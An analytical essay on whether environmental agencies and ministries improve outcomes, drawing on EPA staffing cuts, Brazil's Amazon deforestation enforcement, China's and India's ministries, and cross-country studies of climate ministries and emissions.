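Currie and Walker (2019), in *What Do Economists Have to Say about the Clean Air Act*, attribute the improvement in American air largely to the Act and to the creation of an agency to enforce it. Their effects are hard to separate because both began in the same month, leaving no period when the agency had only the old law or the old health department had the new one.

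The county studies don't help much either. The EPA oversaw both the clean counties and the dirty ones. Comparing them therefore shows what stricter legal requirements achieved under the EPA, but not how much dirtier the air would have been if the old air pollution office, which already enforced emission limits for cars, had stayed in the health department with the same new powers.

Some evidence suggests that the organisation mattered. The health department opposed the lead rules and might have blocked them if it had still been in charge. But it may have been hostile partly because it had lost the work, and might have been friendlier to a rule of its own. The particle results also suggest that the organisation mattered. The law applied to whole counties, but the air improved mainly around monitors that had recorded violations, so officials' choices about where to look evidently affected the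 outcome, although many of those officials worked for states rather than the EPA.

I suspect the statute did more than the agency itself. An EPA with the same staff and only the pre-1970 law would have spent much of its time advising states. But a statute needs people to enforce it, and governments have twice cut the agency's staff heavily while leaving the Clean Air Act in force.

### The cuts of 1981 to 1983

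| Fiscal year | Budget (billions of dollars) | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 4.67 | 13,078 |
| 1981 | 3.03 | 12,667 |
| 1982 | 3.68 | 11,402 |
| 1983 | 3.69 | 10,832 |
| 1988 | 5.03 | 14,442 |
| 2024 | 9.16 | 15,130 |
| 2025 | 9.14 | 14,130 |
| 2026 | 8.82 | 12,312 |

The budgets in EPA's table ignore inflation, and the staff figures since 2017 are ceilings rather than counts of people.

President Reagan took office in January 1981 arguing that federal regulation was holding back the economy and that states should take on more of the work. By 1983 the EPA had lost 17% of its 1980 staff. Its duties had grown, because in December 1980 Congress had created the Superfund programme to clean up toxic waste sites. Critics believed the administration was disabling laws it could not persuade Congress to repeal.

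The EPA's budget rose by 22% between 1981 and 1983, while its staff fell by 14%. The budget includes large grants for projects such as sewage works, so the total is a poor guide to whether the agency has enough inspectors.

Reagan's administrator, Anne Gorsuch, resigned in 1983 during a dispute with Congress over Superfund, and Ruckelshaus returned to run the agency. According to the Environmental Protection Network's *EPA Staffing Fact Sheet*, Reagan later restored the lost posts and added more. It is hard to judge from this period what the staff had been contributing, because a deep recession in 1981 and 1982 closed factories and reduced pollution by itself.

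### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

The second Trump administration sought a far deeper cut of 54%, proposing a 2026 budget of $4.16 billion (EPA, 2025). Congress refused and approved $8.8 billion, only about 3% less than the year before. The staff still shrank by 24% in eight months, from 16,155 in January 2025 to 12,198 in September, by the Environmental Protection Network's figures. *EPA’s research efforts are swayed by administration priorities, official says* (Graham, 2026) reports that the administration also replaced the agency's independent research office with a unit inside the administrator's office.

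To make its case, the administration promised in its budget request to protect core duties, end wasteful spending and restore a proper balance between Washington and the states. The *Budget of the U.S. Government for Fiscal Year 2027* calls "environmental justice" grants wasteful and discriminatory. A December 2025 memo on enforcement told staff to put compliance first. Inside Climate News' *The Trump EPA Is a Toothless Friend of Polluting Industries, Analysis Shows* quotes the memo's reasoning that officials had sometimes demanded more than the law required, and that the resulting arguments delayed the clean-up.

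In the 2025 fiscal year, the EPA concluded 2,127 civil cases, the most in nine years. Its criminal investigations led to charges against 156 defendants, the most since 2016. Companies committed $6.4 billion to correcting violations, up from $5.2 billion.

The total of 2,127 cases is less impressive than it looks. It rose by 276 from the previous year, but it includes, by EPA's count, more than 300 cases about water systems' inventories of lead pipes. Inside Climate News found that the typical order in these cases cost the offender less than $600. Only 49 of all the cases ended in court, the fewest in at least ten years. The fiscal year began in October 2024, so the total also covers President Biden's last months in office.

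The change is clearer in the number of lawsuits. The Environmental Integrity Project's *Environmental Enforcement Plummets in the First Year of Trump’s Second Term* compares the first years of four presidential terms. The number of suits for 2013 can be calculated from its percentages, and Reilly (2026), in *Watchdog*, gives the numbers for 2017 and 2021.

| | 2013 (Obama) | 2017 (Trump) | 2021 (Biden) | 2025 (Trump) |
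|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil suits filed | about 120 | 86 | 67 | 16 |
| Civil suits settled | 186 | 115 | 112 | 40 |
| Fines without a court case, to September (millions of dollars, adjusted for inflation) | 56 | 46 | 49 | 41 |

*Making America Polluted Again* (Sellers, Barrett and colleagues, 2026) found eight new suits in the EPA's database, using a slightly shorter period. Each count is the lowest in its comparison. But the table shows a long decline before 2025, under presidents of both parties. Inside Climate News dates the decline to the 2010 elections, after which Republicans in Congress pressed for cuts to the agency.

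Critics mainly worry that the compliance-first approach weakens deterrence. Suppose a plant saves $1 million a year by leaving its filters off. If the worst it can expect is an order to switch them on, it profits from breaking the law until an inspector arrives, while a competitor that obeyed the law has lost money. The approach might still work if inspections were frequent and orders quick. The EPA made 8,296 inspections in the 2025 fiscal year, slightly fewer than the year before, and now has fewer people to follow them up.

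It is too early to know how the drop in lawsuits in 2025 has affected air quality, because emissions may not change until companies change how they run their plants or put off buying new equipment. The administration has also set out to loosen the rules. *Implications of year 1 Trump Administration policies for Americans' lung health* lists plans to weaken the limit on fine particles and the controls on mercury, among 31 deregulatory actions announced in March 2025. If air quality worsens, researchers will again struggle to separate the effect of a weaker agency from that of weaker rules.

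The EPA's recovery from Reagan's cuts gives some idea of how long rebuilding an agency takes. Staff numbers reached their low point in 1983 and did not pass the 1980 level again until 1987, even though Reagan was by then rebuilding the agency.

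## Environment ministries in Brazil, India and China

The American agency had a powerful new law from its first month, so its record is little guide to what an environment ministry achieves without one. The national environment ministries of Brazil, India and China have worked under a wider range of conditions. They have nearly the same name, but in the 2000s Brazil's pressed its government to cut greenhouse gas emissions, India's argued against cutting them, and China's was not in charge of policy on emissions.

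Brazil is the most useful case of the three because its environment ministry existed throughout a period when deforestation in the Amazon fell by more than four-fifths, almost tripled, and then fell by three-quarters. The ministry's existence alone therefore cannot explain these changes.

### Who was in charge of climate policy

*Seizing policy windows* (Aamodt and Stensdal, 2017) uses 97 interviews to trace climate policy in Brazil, India and China from 2000 to 2015. In 2000, none of the three had a domestic policy for limiting emissions, and each had made a different kind of body responsible for climate change.

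| | In charge at first | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Foreign ministry | The environment ministry began working on climate in 2003 |
| India | Environment ministry | The prime minister set up a council in 2007. From 2008 other ministries handled climate policy in their own fields, and the environment ministry kept the UN talks |
| China | Meteorological Administration until 1998, then the planning commission | The environment ministry took over in 2018 |

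Brazil's environment ministry pushed for climate policy and India's did not, though political scientists had generally expected environment ministries to do so. Aamodt (2018), in *Environmental Ministries as Climate Policy Drivers*, attributes the difference to three main factors: whether the country had historically treated environmental policy as a domestic or an international issue, the ministry's formal role in international climate talks, and the "institutional climate logics" that developed from the first two. These logics are roughly the assumptions officials come to share about what climate policy is for and who should pay for it.

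India's environment ministry represented the country in the UN climate negotiations, where India argued that rich countries had caused climate change and should deal with it. Its officials therefore saw limits on Indian emissions as a concession. If they had proposed a domestic rule to make steel plants 10% more efficient, foreign negotiators could have asked India to write the same promise into a treaty, which would have weakened the position the officials were defending abroad. They accepted domestic measures in 2008 only on condition that India did not present them as targets in the talks.

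Brazil's foreign ministry, which handled the climate negotiations, resisted linking deforestation to climate change because it feared Brazil would lose some of its sovereignty over the Amazon. The environment ministry had no such position to defend, and deforestation was already a familiar dispute in domestic politics. *Comparing Climate Policy Processes in India, Brazil, and South Africa* (Upadhyaya, Fridahl et al., 2018) found that Brazil aligned a UN scheme for voluntary emission cuts with its domestic policy, while India largely ignored the scheme.

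India developed its climate policy mostly outside its environment ministry. Centre for Policy Research (2021) describes a "rapid mushrooming" of planning bodies between 2007 and 2009, when rich countries were pressing India to act. The prime minister's council produced a national plan with eight "missions". The best implemented were those on solar power and energy efficiency, which the renewable energy and power ministries ran. But because the work was spread across many bodies, many state governments were unsure what they were responsible for, and measures to adapt to a warmer climate moved slowly.

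Aamodt's explanation is persuasive about India's officials, but two countries are too few to separate three factors, and the countries' different sources of emissions suggest a simpler one. In 2012, changes in land use, mostly deforestation, produced 44% of Brazil's emissions, while energy produced 70% of India's. Brazil's environment ministry could therefore cut emissions by enforcing forest laws it already administered. India's environment ministry would have had to tell the power ministry how to generate electricity, in a country whose emissions per person were a quarter of Brazil's.

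### How Brazil polices the Amazon

Brazil's National Institute for Space Research (INPE) measures deforestation by satellite. It belongs to the science ministry, so the environment ministry doesn't evaluate its own performance. According to slides from the Brazilian government (2025), INPE runs one system that adds up the area cleared each year and another that has issued daily alerts since 2004 to guide enforcement.

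Alerts about land clearing go to Ibama, the enforcement agency of Brazil's environment ministry. Its inspectors can travel to the site, fine whoever is responsible, forbid any use of the land and seize equipment.

The table gives INPE's annual totals in square kilometres. Each year runs from August to July, so "2023" began in August 2022.

| Year | Cleared | Year | Cleared | Year | Cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
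| 2004 | 27,772 | 2012 | 4,571 | 2020 | 10,851 |
| 2005 | 19,014 | 2013 | 5,891 | 2021 | 13,038 |
| 2006 | 14,286 | 2014 | 5,012 | 2022 | 11,594 |
| 2007 | 11,651 | 2015 | 6,207 | 2023 | 9,064 |
| 2008 | 12,911 | 2016 | 7,893 | 2024 | 6,518 |
| 2009 | 7,464 | 2017 | 6,947 | 2025 | 5,731 |
| 2010 | 7,000 | 2018 | 7,536 | 2026 | 3,335 |
| 2011 | 6,418 | 2019 | 10,129 | | |

The last figure, from INPE's *Estimativa de desmatamento na Amazônia Legal para 2026 é de 3.335 km²* (2026), is an estimate that the institute will revise. Past revisions have been small. INPE first estimated 6,288 km² for 2024, and *Estimativa de desmatamento na Amazônia Legal para 2025 é de 5.796 km2* (2025) puts the final figure at 6,518 km². A correction of that size would still leave 2026 with the lowest total since measurements began in 1988.

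The annual deforestation totals count only completely cleared land. They exclude forest that burns but stays standing, so they can reach a record low even in a bad year for fires.

### The fall from 2004 to 2012

President Lula da Silva took office in 2003 and appointed Marina Silva, a well-known environmentalist, as environment minister. She hired people from campaign groups and research institutes, and in 2004 they wrote a plan to control deforestation. The ministry had existed for more than a decade by then, and Brazil's forest laws were much older but poorly enforced.

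The plan drew on powers that the environment ministry didn't have. The president's own office coordinated it across about a dozen ministries. From 2008, the council in charge of monetary policy barred banks from lending to Amazon farms unless the owners showed that they were following environmental rules. Most farmers need a loan before each planting season, so this rule was harder to ignore than a fine, which a farmer might disregard for years.

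Lula's party had few ties to large landowners, which helped. It also helped that the other parties in his coalition were reluctant to oppose government proposals because, as Aamodt and Stensdal note, the ruling party was bribing them with secret monthly payments.

In these years under Lula, the ministry got most of what it wanted on forests but lost on energy. In 2009 it helped draft a climate law that covered every major source of emissions. The mines and energy ministry, which a powerful coalition partner controlled, objected to the parts about energy, and Lula vetoed them when he signed the law.

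Silva's conflicts with colleagues could also create problems for the president. Hochstetler, a political scientist who studies Brazil's environmental politics, notes that ministers' ambitions sometimes undercut presidents' efforts to hold coalitions together and build infrastructure, especially when Silva was minister. She resigned in 2008, and deforestation kept falling for four more years. The policy evidently didn't depend on a single minister once the president's office and the banks were involved.

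### The rise from 2012 to 2021

In 2012 Congress revised the Forest Code, Brazil's main law on clearing private land. The revision forgave some earlier illegal deforestation and weakened protection in some areas. By then several senior officials had left the environment ministry, and the new minister supported the revision. In 2013 the government moved coordination of the anti-deforestation plan from the president's office to the environment ministry. This gave the ministry more formal responsibility, but it now had to direct other ministries of equal rank without the president's authority.

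Deforestation rose by 65% between 2012 and 2018, before Jair Bolsonaro became president in January 2019. He is therefore not to blame for the whole increase, although the steepest part came after he took office. The annual total passed 10,000 square kilometres in 2019 for the first time in more than a decade and peaked at 13,038 in 2021.

Bolsonaro kept Brazil's environment ministry but cut back its work on climate and enforcement. His government closed the climate departments in both the environment and foreign ministries, according to Science Norway, and the new environment minister announced a three-month halt to cooperation with campaign groups. A 2019 decree required a conciliation hearing before most environmental fines could proceed. Inspectors could still issue fines, but the authorities held very few hearings, so cases piled up and landowners could reasonably expect never to pay.

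*Climate institutions in Brazil* (Hochstetler 2021) describes three decades in which Brazil built climate institutions and then dismantled them. The kind of count used to study how environment ministries spread worldwide would show no change in Brazil after 2018.

### The fall since 2021

Lula returned to office in January 2023, brought Silva back as minister and added "climate change" to the ministry's name. The Brazilian government (2025) credits his administration with halving deforestation between 2022 and 2025. Crítica's *Desmatamento cai 41,8% na Amazônia e 23,8% no Cerrado em um ano* (2026) reports that deforestation in the Amazon fell a further 42% the following year.

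Funds for environmental enforcement and fire control also reached a record in 2026, according to Crítica's *Governo alcança volume histórico des recursos para combater desmatamento e queimadas* (2026). They were 24% higher than in 2025 and 133% higher, after inflation, than under the previous government. These funds are only part of the ministry's budget, and much of the money pays for temporary firefighters and hired aircraft. But the increase funded fieldwork, which is the opposite of budget capture.

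The government made the latest addition to this funding, 337.5 million reais, in response to Supreme Court orders to strengthen the prevention and control of forest fires. Ibama received 194.4 million and the agency that runs protected areas received the rest. A court that can order spending gives a ministry some support that doesn't depend on the president.

Fines are a less reliable sign of effort. In November 2026 the Ministério do Meio Ambiente announced 172.5 million reais in fines during operations against fires in two Amazon states, in *Governo do Brasil extingue mais de 630 incêndios florestais*. Two weeks earlier, Ibama had annulled the fines of 138 people and companies, as Marques (2026) reported in *Ibama anuncia ‘extinção de punibilidade’ de grileiros e desmatadores da Amazônia*. "Extinção de punibilidade" means that the state has lost its right to punish, as can happen when a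 case takes too long. An agency can announce large fines every month and still collect very little, and a fall in the number of fines could mean fewer inspections or less crime. Bans on using cleared land and seizures of equipment probably deter more, because they cost the offender money at once.

Meanwhile the environment ministry lost powers. Lula had no majority of his own in Congress, which in 2023 rewrote his plan for organising the government. It moved the national water agency to the regional development ministry and the rural land registry to the ministry for public management. The registry matters for enforcement because landowners use it to declare the boundaries of their farms and the forest they have to keep. Without it, an inspector who sees a clearing on a satellite image may not know whom to fine.

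Deforestation nonetheless fell in each of the next three years. Ibama could still consult the registry, so the loss was smaller than it looked on an organisation chart. The decline in deforestation also suggests that a ministry's exact functions mattered less than whether the rest of the government cooperated. The ministers' explanations, reported by A Crítica, support this interpretation. João Paulo Capobianco, environment minister by October 2026, stressed agreements with state governors and mayors of all parties, and the president's chief of staff stressed coordination among ministries. The government also listed almost 8,000 investigations into environmental crimes since 2023 by the federal police, who report to the justice ministry.

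### Politics or prices?

Deforestation followed commodity prices for the first few years, but not afterwards. Farmers clear more forest when beef and soya fetch more, so prices rather than politics could explain the early swings. Soya and beef prices fell after 2004, recovered in 2007 and 2008, and fell again in the financial crisis, and deforestation did the same. But soya prices reached a record in 2012, the year when deforestation reached its lowest point of that period.

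Assunção, Gandour and Rocha (2015), in *Deforestation slowdown in the Brazilian Amazon*, tried to separate the effect of policy from that of farm prices by comparing Amazon municipalities between 2002 and 2009. They found that prices did affect clearing, but estimated that, after accounting for this, the policies begun in 2004 and 2008 had prevented about 73,000 square kilometres of deforestation, or 56% of what would otherwise have happened.

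The same three economists later used cloud cover to isolate the effect of enforcement. Satellites cannot see through cloud, so inspectors receive fewer alerts about overcast places and visit them less. In *DETER-ing Deforestation in the Amazon* (2023), they found that more enforcement reduced clearing and that offenders did not move to neighbouring areas. Because cloud cover does not depend on beef prices or on who is president, this is unusually good evidence that inspectors reduce deforestation.

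Prices may still explain part of the recent fall in deforestation, because soya has become much cheaper since 2022. Brazil's agriculture minister has also pointed to the growing number of foreign buyers, including the European Union, that refuse goods from deforested land. But most of the cleared land in the Amazon is cattle pasture, and cattle prices in Brazil rose sharply in late 2024 while deforestation kept falling.

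The Cerrado, a savanna south and east of the Amazon, offers a rough comparison. The two regions share a president and an environment ministry, and their farmers sell into the same markets. But the Forest Code requires owners in the Amazon forest to keep 80% of their land wild, compared with 20% in most of the Cerrado, so much of the clearing in the Cerrado is legal and Ibama cannot stop it. In 2023 deforestation fell by 22% in the Amazon and rose slightly in the Cerrado. Since then it has fallen in both, to 5,517 square kilometres in the Cerrado in 2026. Political backing apparently worked fastest where inspectors had a strong law to enforce.

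Political backing thus explains the record much better than the ministry's existence does, but it doesn't explain everything. Deforestation fell by 11% in 2022, when Bolsonaro was still president, and it rose under Dilma Rousseff, whom Lula had chosen as his successor. It would also be circular to infer from a good year that the government was supportive. Appointments, budgets and vetoes are better evidence of support because observers can see them before the satellite figures arrive.

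The ministry still mattered. Lula could cut deforestation quickly after 2023 because Ibama, the satellite alerts and the forest laws had survived. Without inspectors already in place, he would have needed years to train them.

### China's environment ministry gains rank

China's case is more about rank. In March 2008 the State Environmental Protection Administration became the Ministry of Environmental Protection and joined the ministries that make up the State Council, China's cabinet. The agency's head had already held a minister's rank for ten years.

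Rank has practical effects in China that it lacks elsewhere. The state owns many of the largest polluters, and some of these companies rank as high as a deputy minister. Aamodt and Stensdal explain that lower-ranking officials struggle to instruct such companies, which find it harder to resist an order from a ministry or the State Council. Being in the cabinet also gave environmental officials a better chance to influence economic plans before the government settled them. A white paper for China, supported by Energy Foundation (2008) and published a month after the promotion, aimed to increase this influence and improve enforcement.

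Even after China promoted its environment agency to a ministry, the National Development and Reform Commission, the powerful body that plans the economy, kept control over energy and climate. When officials debated how to price carbon, the finance ministry wanted a tax and the commission wanted a market. Each would have run the system it proposed, and the commission won. The environment ministry was not a leading contender, although it was formally responsible for pollution.

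The agency's promotion to a ministry also doesn't explain when China's air improved. The five-year plan for 2006 to 2010 included a binding target to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 10%, and local leaders were held responsible for meeting it. Those emissions were already falling before the promotion. Fine particles, the most harmful common pollutant, stayed very high for five years after it and began to fall steeply only after 2013, when public anger about smog led the government to set targets for them as well. By 2021 they had fallen by about 40%.

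In 2018 China created a larger Ministry of Ecology and Environment. It took over climate policy from the planning commission and gained responsibility for land and water quality, according to World Politics Review's *Will a Centralized Environmental Policy Speed Up the Greening of Chinese Society?* (2018). Energy Foundation China's *A New Ministry to Co-Control Pollutant and Carbon Emissions* (2018) pointed out that the previous ministry had never managed to get the climate mandate. Moving climate policy to the environment ministry made technical sense because a coal boiler emits soot and carbon dioxide from the same chimney, so one inspector can check both.

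Even so, the foundation recommended new high-level leadership groups to coordinate the ministries. This was sensible because the planning commission kept its influence over energy. In January 2021 a central environmental inspection team publicly criticised the national energy regulator for letting companies build too many coal plants. But approvals of new coal plants surged the following year, which shows that the inspectors could not stop the regulator.

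### Inspectors who depended on the governments they policed

The larger problem was at the local level, where China's environment ministry, with only a few hundred staff in Beijing, relied on environment bureaus to inspect factories. The ministry gave the bureaus technical guidance, but the county or city government paid their staff and chose their directors.

A Chinese county's largest taxpayer might be a paper mill that pours waste into the river. The mill's taxes help fund the county's environment bureau, and the county's leaders win promotion partly through economic growth. If the bureau's director closes the mill, the leaders lose revenue and can replace the director. The ministry in Beijing may never learn of the pollution, because the same bureau reports on the river's water quality.

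The central government has attacked this arrangement in several ways since about 2013:

- It installed automatic air monitors that send readings directly to Beijing.
- From late 2015 it sent inspection teams to every province, with the authority to question local leaders as well as companies. The first round led to penalties for more than 18,000 officials.
- From 2016 it began to move control of the bureaus upwards. County bureaus became branches of the city bureau, and provinces took over much of the monitoring.

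The clearest evidence that Chinese cities underreported air pollution comes from the switch to automatic monitoring. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared reported levels of airborne particles just before and just after each city automated its monitoring. Reported levels jumped by 35% at once and stayed higher. The air had not suddenly become dirtier, so the earlier reports must have been far too low. Residents also began to search online for masks and air filters more often, which suggests that the false figures had left them less protected.

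Officials still cheated after monitoring was automated, but tampering with a monitor was riskier than typing in a false number. In 2016 officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton into the air inlets of monitors to lower the readings, and a court later convicted them.

Accurate monitors can also concentrate effort in the wrong places. He, Wang and Zhang (2020), in *Watering Down Environmental Regulation in China*, studied factories along rivers in the 2000s, when officials' careers already depended partly on water quality readings. A monitor detects only pollution that enters the river upstream of it. By one common measure of water pollution, factories just upstream of a monitor discharged at least 57% less than factories just downstream. An earlier comparison of counties found that American regulators also made the most progress around monitors with bad readings.

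The effect of moving the bureaus is harder to establish. Provinces made the change at different times, which should help researchers isolate its effect, but the inspection teams arrived in the same years and the targets for cleaner air were already in force. Most of the improvement in China's air between 2013 and 2017 came before the new chain of command was complete. The change is also limited because a city government may protect its steelworks just as a county government protects its paper mill.

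### Comparing 42 agencies

Brazil, India and China could be unusual. Greenstein's *Inside the Black Box of Environmental Bureaucracy* combines existing datasets to compare 42 national environmental agencies on six continents. The agencies differ substantially in their independence, who manages them, their functions and how they involve citizens.

Greenstein also examines what might explain the variation, including political systems, wealth and foreign donors, and how agencies' features relate to greenhouse gases, local pollution and biodiversity. These relationships are hard to interpret with only 42 agencies. For example, rich countries can usually afford both independent agencies and cleaner power stations, so the two may be correlated even if independence has no effect. Greenstein describes the understanding gained from the comparison as preliminary.

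A follow-up paper, *Bureaucratic Professionalism and its effects on C02 Mitigation* (Greenstein, 2025), focuses on three features of a bureaucracy: hiring on merit, secure careers and protection from political interference. Brazil's experience suggests why these might matter for carbon emissions. Its civil servants win permanent posts through open competition, but new political leaders usually reshuffle the bureaucracy. An inspector with a permanent post can therefore outlast a hostile minister, but may have to work under a hostile boss until that minister leaves.

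## Climate ministries and their measured effect on emissions

Greenstein's 42 environmental agencies differ in so many ways that it is hard to isolate the effect of any one feature. Climate ministries are easier to study because most are recent, which lets researchers compare a country's emissions before and after it created one. Ariadne (2023), a German research project on the energy transition, classes climate ministries as "climate institutions", along with climate laws, advisory bodies and parliamentary committees on climate policy.

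Limberg, Steinebach and Nyrup made this comparison for 169 countries from 2000 to 2021. Thirty-eight of the countries created a climate ministry in those years, but eight of those no longer had one in 2021.

### A fall of one tonne per person

In the year after a country created a climate ministry, its emissions fell by 0.36 tonnes per person more than those of countries without one, according to King's College London. After five years, the gap had grown to 1.06 tonnes.

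An effect of 1.06 tonnes per person is very large. The world emits a little under five tonnes of carbon dioxide per person a year, so this is more than a fifth of the average. In a rich country that emits ten tonnes per person, it would still be about a tenth.

*Effects of carbon pricing and other climate policies on CO2 emissions* (2024) covers OECD members and large emerging economies. It estimates that a substantial tightening of climate policy (one standard deviation) lowers emissions per person by about 1.5% in the short run and 6% in the long run. The 1.06-tonne fall associated with a new ministry would equal 6% only in a country that emits almost 18 tonnes per person, which is more than the United States emits today. A new ministry therefore appears to reduce emissions more than a substantial tightening of policy does, even though the number of policies did not rise significantly.

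One possible reason is that an average in tonnes gives most weight to the heaviest emitters. Suppose nine countries each cut their emissions by 0.1 tonnes per person after creating a ministry, and an oil-rich tenth country cut its own by 9.7 tonnes. The average cut would be 1.06 tonnes, although the typical ministry had achieved very little. The real result can't be that lopsided, because a single outlier would make the estimate too uncertain to be statistically significant, and Limberg, Steinebach and Nyrup describe their estimate as robust. But less extreme differences between heavy emitters and other countries could still inflate it.

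The speed of the fall is also surprising. A third of the five-year effect appeared within a year, when most new ministries would still have been settling in, by White and Dunleavy's estimate. Cars, boilers and power stations last for many years, so even a well-run ministry has few ways to cut a country's emissions by several per cent in a year. It might persuade power companies to burn gas instead of coal in plants they already own. But a recession or a change of government at about the same time seems at least as likely to explain the fall.

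### Why emissions might fall without new policies

Limberg, Steinebach and Nyrup found no significant rise in policies, and infer that a climate ministry mainly makes existing measures more effective by acting as a focal point for climate action.

This reasoning by elimination leaves other possibilities open. For example, some of the new ministries could have tightened old policies without adding any, which a count of policies would not show. A government that raises its carbon tax from €10 to €50 a tonne has as many policies as before. Arvanitopoulos and colleagues report a correlation of 71% between the number of a country's climate policies and an OECD index of their strictness. The two usually rise together, but a correlation of that size leaves about half of the variation in strictness unexplained (0.71² ≈ 0.5).

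Alternatively, the ministries may have done very little, and something else may have reduced emissions. Direct evidence for the focal-point explanation would have to come from inside governments, such as records of transport ministries meeting deadlines they used to miss, or of energy ministers dropping proposals after the climate minister objected.

### Greener governments

The most obvious alternative explanation is that voters elect a greener government, which creates a climate ministry and also cuts emissions in other ways. Limberg, Steinebach and Nyrup's check on earlier emissions would miss this if the government did both in the same year.

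Britain's Department of Energy and Climate Change opened in October 2008. In November, Parliament passed the Climate Change Act, which set legally binding limits on emissions and created an independent committee to monitor them. The economy was already in a deep recession. Emissions fell steeply in 2009, but because these events came so close together, anyone who only compared emissions before and after the department opened would wrongly attribute the whole fall to it.

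Some evidence supports each part of the alternative explanation. Leinaweaver and Thomson note that prime ministers' parties have considerable influence over how governments divide up ministries, and can use it to get the policies they want. They also cite Jensen and Spoon (2011), who found that greener and more united governments made faster progress towards their environmental targets.

Leinaweaver and Thomson tested whether green parties change policy once in office. They took 55 disputed environmental issues from proposed EU laws, such as whether burning waste should count as recovering it. Interviews with 103 officials established the position of each of up to 27 governments. They measured how green each party was by the share of its manifesto devoted to protecting the environment.

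They also separated centralised governments, where the prime minister's office and cabinet committees hold ministries to a common position, from decentralised ones, where ministers have more freedom. The table shows the estimated chance that a government took the weakest or the strongest environmental position on an issue.

| | Weakest position | Strongest position |
|---|---|---|
| Centralised, least green prime minister's party | 64% | 7% |
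| Centralised, greenest prime minister's party | 37% | 40% |
| Decentralised, least green environment minister's party | 76% | 5% |
| Decentralised, greenest environment minister's party | 33% | 37% |

In centralised governments, the environment minister's party made no significant difference. In decentralised governments, the prime minister's party made none.

A change of party can therefore shift a country's environmental policy substantially while its ministries stay the same. That makes the alternative explanation for the fall in emissions more plausible. The results also suggest that a climate ministry will matter less in a centralised government such as Britain's, where the prime minister's views count for more than the responsible minister's. But the study measured what governments asked for in negotiations, which is only indirectly related to their countries' emissions.

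Leinaweaver and Thomson cite an earlier study by Knill and colleagues (2010), which found that governments in 18 OECD countries adopted more environmental measures when they had a minister responsible only for the environment. Limberg, Steinebach and Nyrup found no such increase for climate ministries. The two findings are compatible because they concern different ministries and policies, but the earlier one could also reflect greener governments being more likely both to appoint such a minister and to adopt more measures.

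A better test would compare equally green governments, only some of which had created a climate ministry. Another possible test is to look at the eight countries that gave up their ministries. If the ministries had been holding emissions down, emissions there should have risen relative to other countries. But a government that closes its climate ministry probably cares less about the climate anyway, so a rise could reflect that rather than the loss of the ministry.

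### Do ministries make other policies work better?

Arvanitopoulos and colleagues tested more directly whether climate policies achieve more in countries with a ministry. They studied 3,917 policies that 43 countries adopted between 2000 and 2022, and measured carbon dioxide emissions per unit of economic output, known as emission intensity. On average, each extra policy was associated with a fall of about 0.055% in emission intensity. They estimate that all the policies together prevented 3.1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions in 2022.

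A published study concludes that dedicated energy or climate ministries amplify the effect of climate policies. Oxford's Environmental Change Institute gives the public a similar account, listing both ministries and long-term targets as things that strengthen policy. The published numbers don't clearly support the finding about ministries.

The statistical model has one term for having a ministry and another, an interaction, for how the ministry's effect changes as policies accumulate. Together they give the estimated difference between a country with a ministry and an otherwise similar one without:

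−0.0471 + 0.000847 × number of policies

The outcome is a logarithm, so −0.0471 means about 4.6% lower intensity. The interaction is positive, so the ministry's apparent benefit shrinks with each extra policy and reaches zero at about 56 policies (0.0471 ÷ 0.000847).

| Number of policies | Estimated difference in emission intensity with a ministry |
|---|---|
| 0 | −4.6% |
| 39 (average over the whole period) | −1.4% |
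| 56 | about 0 |
| 91 (average country in 2022) | +3.0% |

At face value, ministries had stopped helping in the average country by 2022. The crossing point of 56 is approximate because both coefficients have wide margins of error.

The Methods section uses the same numbers to estimate the effect of each extra policy. In countries without a ministry, the coefficient for each extra policy is −0.00110. In countries with one, it is −0.00110 + 0.000847, or about −0.00025. Arvanitopoulos and colleagues point out that this sum is still negative, so more policies are associated with lower emission intensity even in countries with a ministry, but they acknowledge that it is smaller in magnitude than the figure for countries without one.

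Their reading supports the claim that policies work in countries with ministries, but not that ministries amplify them, since each policy is estimated to achieve less than a quarter as much there as elsewhere. The same paper does show the pattern expected from amplification for countries with an absolute target for cutting emissions and for members of the International Energy Agency. In both groups the interaction is negative, so each extra policy goes with a larger fall in intensity.

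The study's results do not show that ministries weaken climate policy. The study counts energy and climate ministries together, and an energy ministry may have a mandate to promote oil or gas. The model also compares each country with itself over time, so a country that had an energy ministry throughout contributes nothing to the estimate of −0.0471. Such a country does affect the interaction, because its number of policies kept growing. The positive interaction may therefore partly reflect other differences between countries with long-standing energy ministries and the rest. Arvanitopoulos and colleagues say their models cannot establish causality.

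Their estimate is also much smaller than Limberg, Steinebach and Nyrup's. At an average number of policies, having a ministry is associated with 1.4% lower emission intensity. If output stayed the same, emissions would be about 0.07 tonnes per person lower at the world average, compared with 1.06 tonnes in the other study. The two studies differ in their countries, outcomes and definitions of a ministry, so neither refutes the other. But a modest effect is more plausible than a fall of a fifth, and there is little evidence that it comes from making other policies more effective.

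### Who carries out the rules

If ministries do make existing policies more effective, they probably do so through better enforcement. Steinebach's *Instrument choice, implementation structures, and the effectiveness of environmental policies* examined about 530 changes to clean air policy in 14 OECD countries between 1990 and 2014. About 93% were direct rules, such as emission limits and bans. The rest were mostly taxes, subsidies and labels.

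Steinebach scored the arrangements for carrying out each policy from 0 to 4, with one point for each of these features:

- A single authority was in charge.
- The authority specialised in the environment.
- It belonged to central government.
- No private bodies took part.

On average, new rules had no detectable effect on pollution, but they did better where the score was high. Steinebach reports that the most ambitious changes were associated with falls in emissions of 2.5 percentage points at a score of 3 and 4.9 points at a score of 4, relative to 1990 levels. Taxes, subsidies and labels showed no clear effect at any score, but there were too few to conclude much.

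The result for a score of 3 is weaker than it sounds. Steinebach also scored the ambition of each country's changes. In 2001, for example, Austria tightened limits for cars and lorries and required new emission controls on cars, which earned it 5 points. According to the published coefficients, each point of ambition changes emissions by 1.283 − 0.446 × score. For a year like Austria's, that implies these changes in emissions:

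| Score | Effect of the new rules (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 0 | +6.4 |
| 3 | −0.3 |
| 4 | −2.5 |

It seems that most of the reported fall at a score of 3 would have happened without new rules. Tighter limits are also unlikely to explain the large rise at a score of 0. Low scores may partly reflect other problems, such as fast-growing traffic.

Steinebach describes the high-scoring arrangements as well equipped, but the score doesn't include staff or budgets, because figures were unavailable for most of the countries. An agency that lost half its inspectors would still get the same score. Steinebach acknowledges the problem and gives the American EPA under President Trump as an example.

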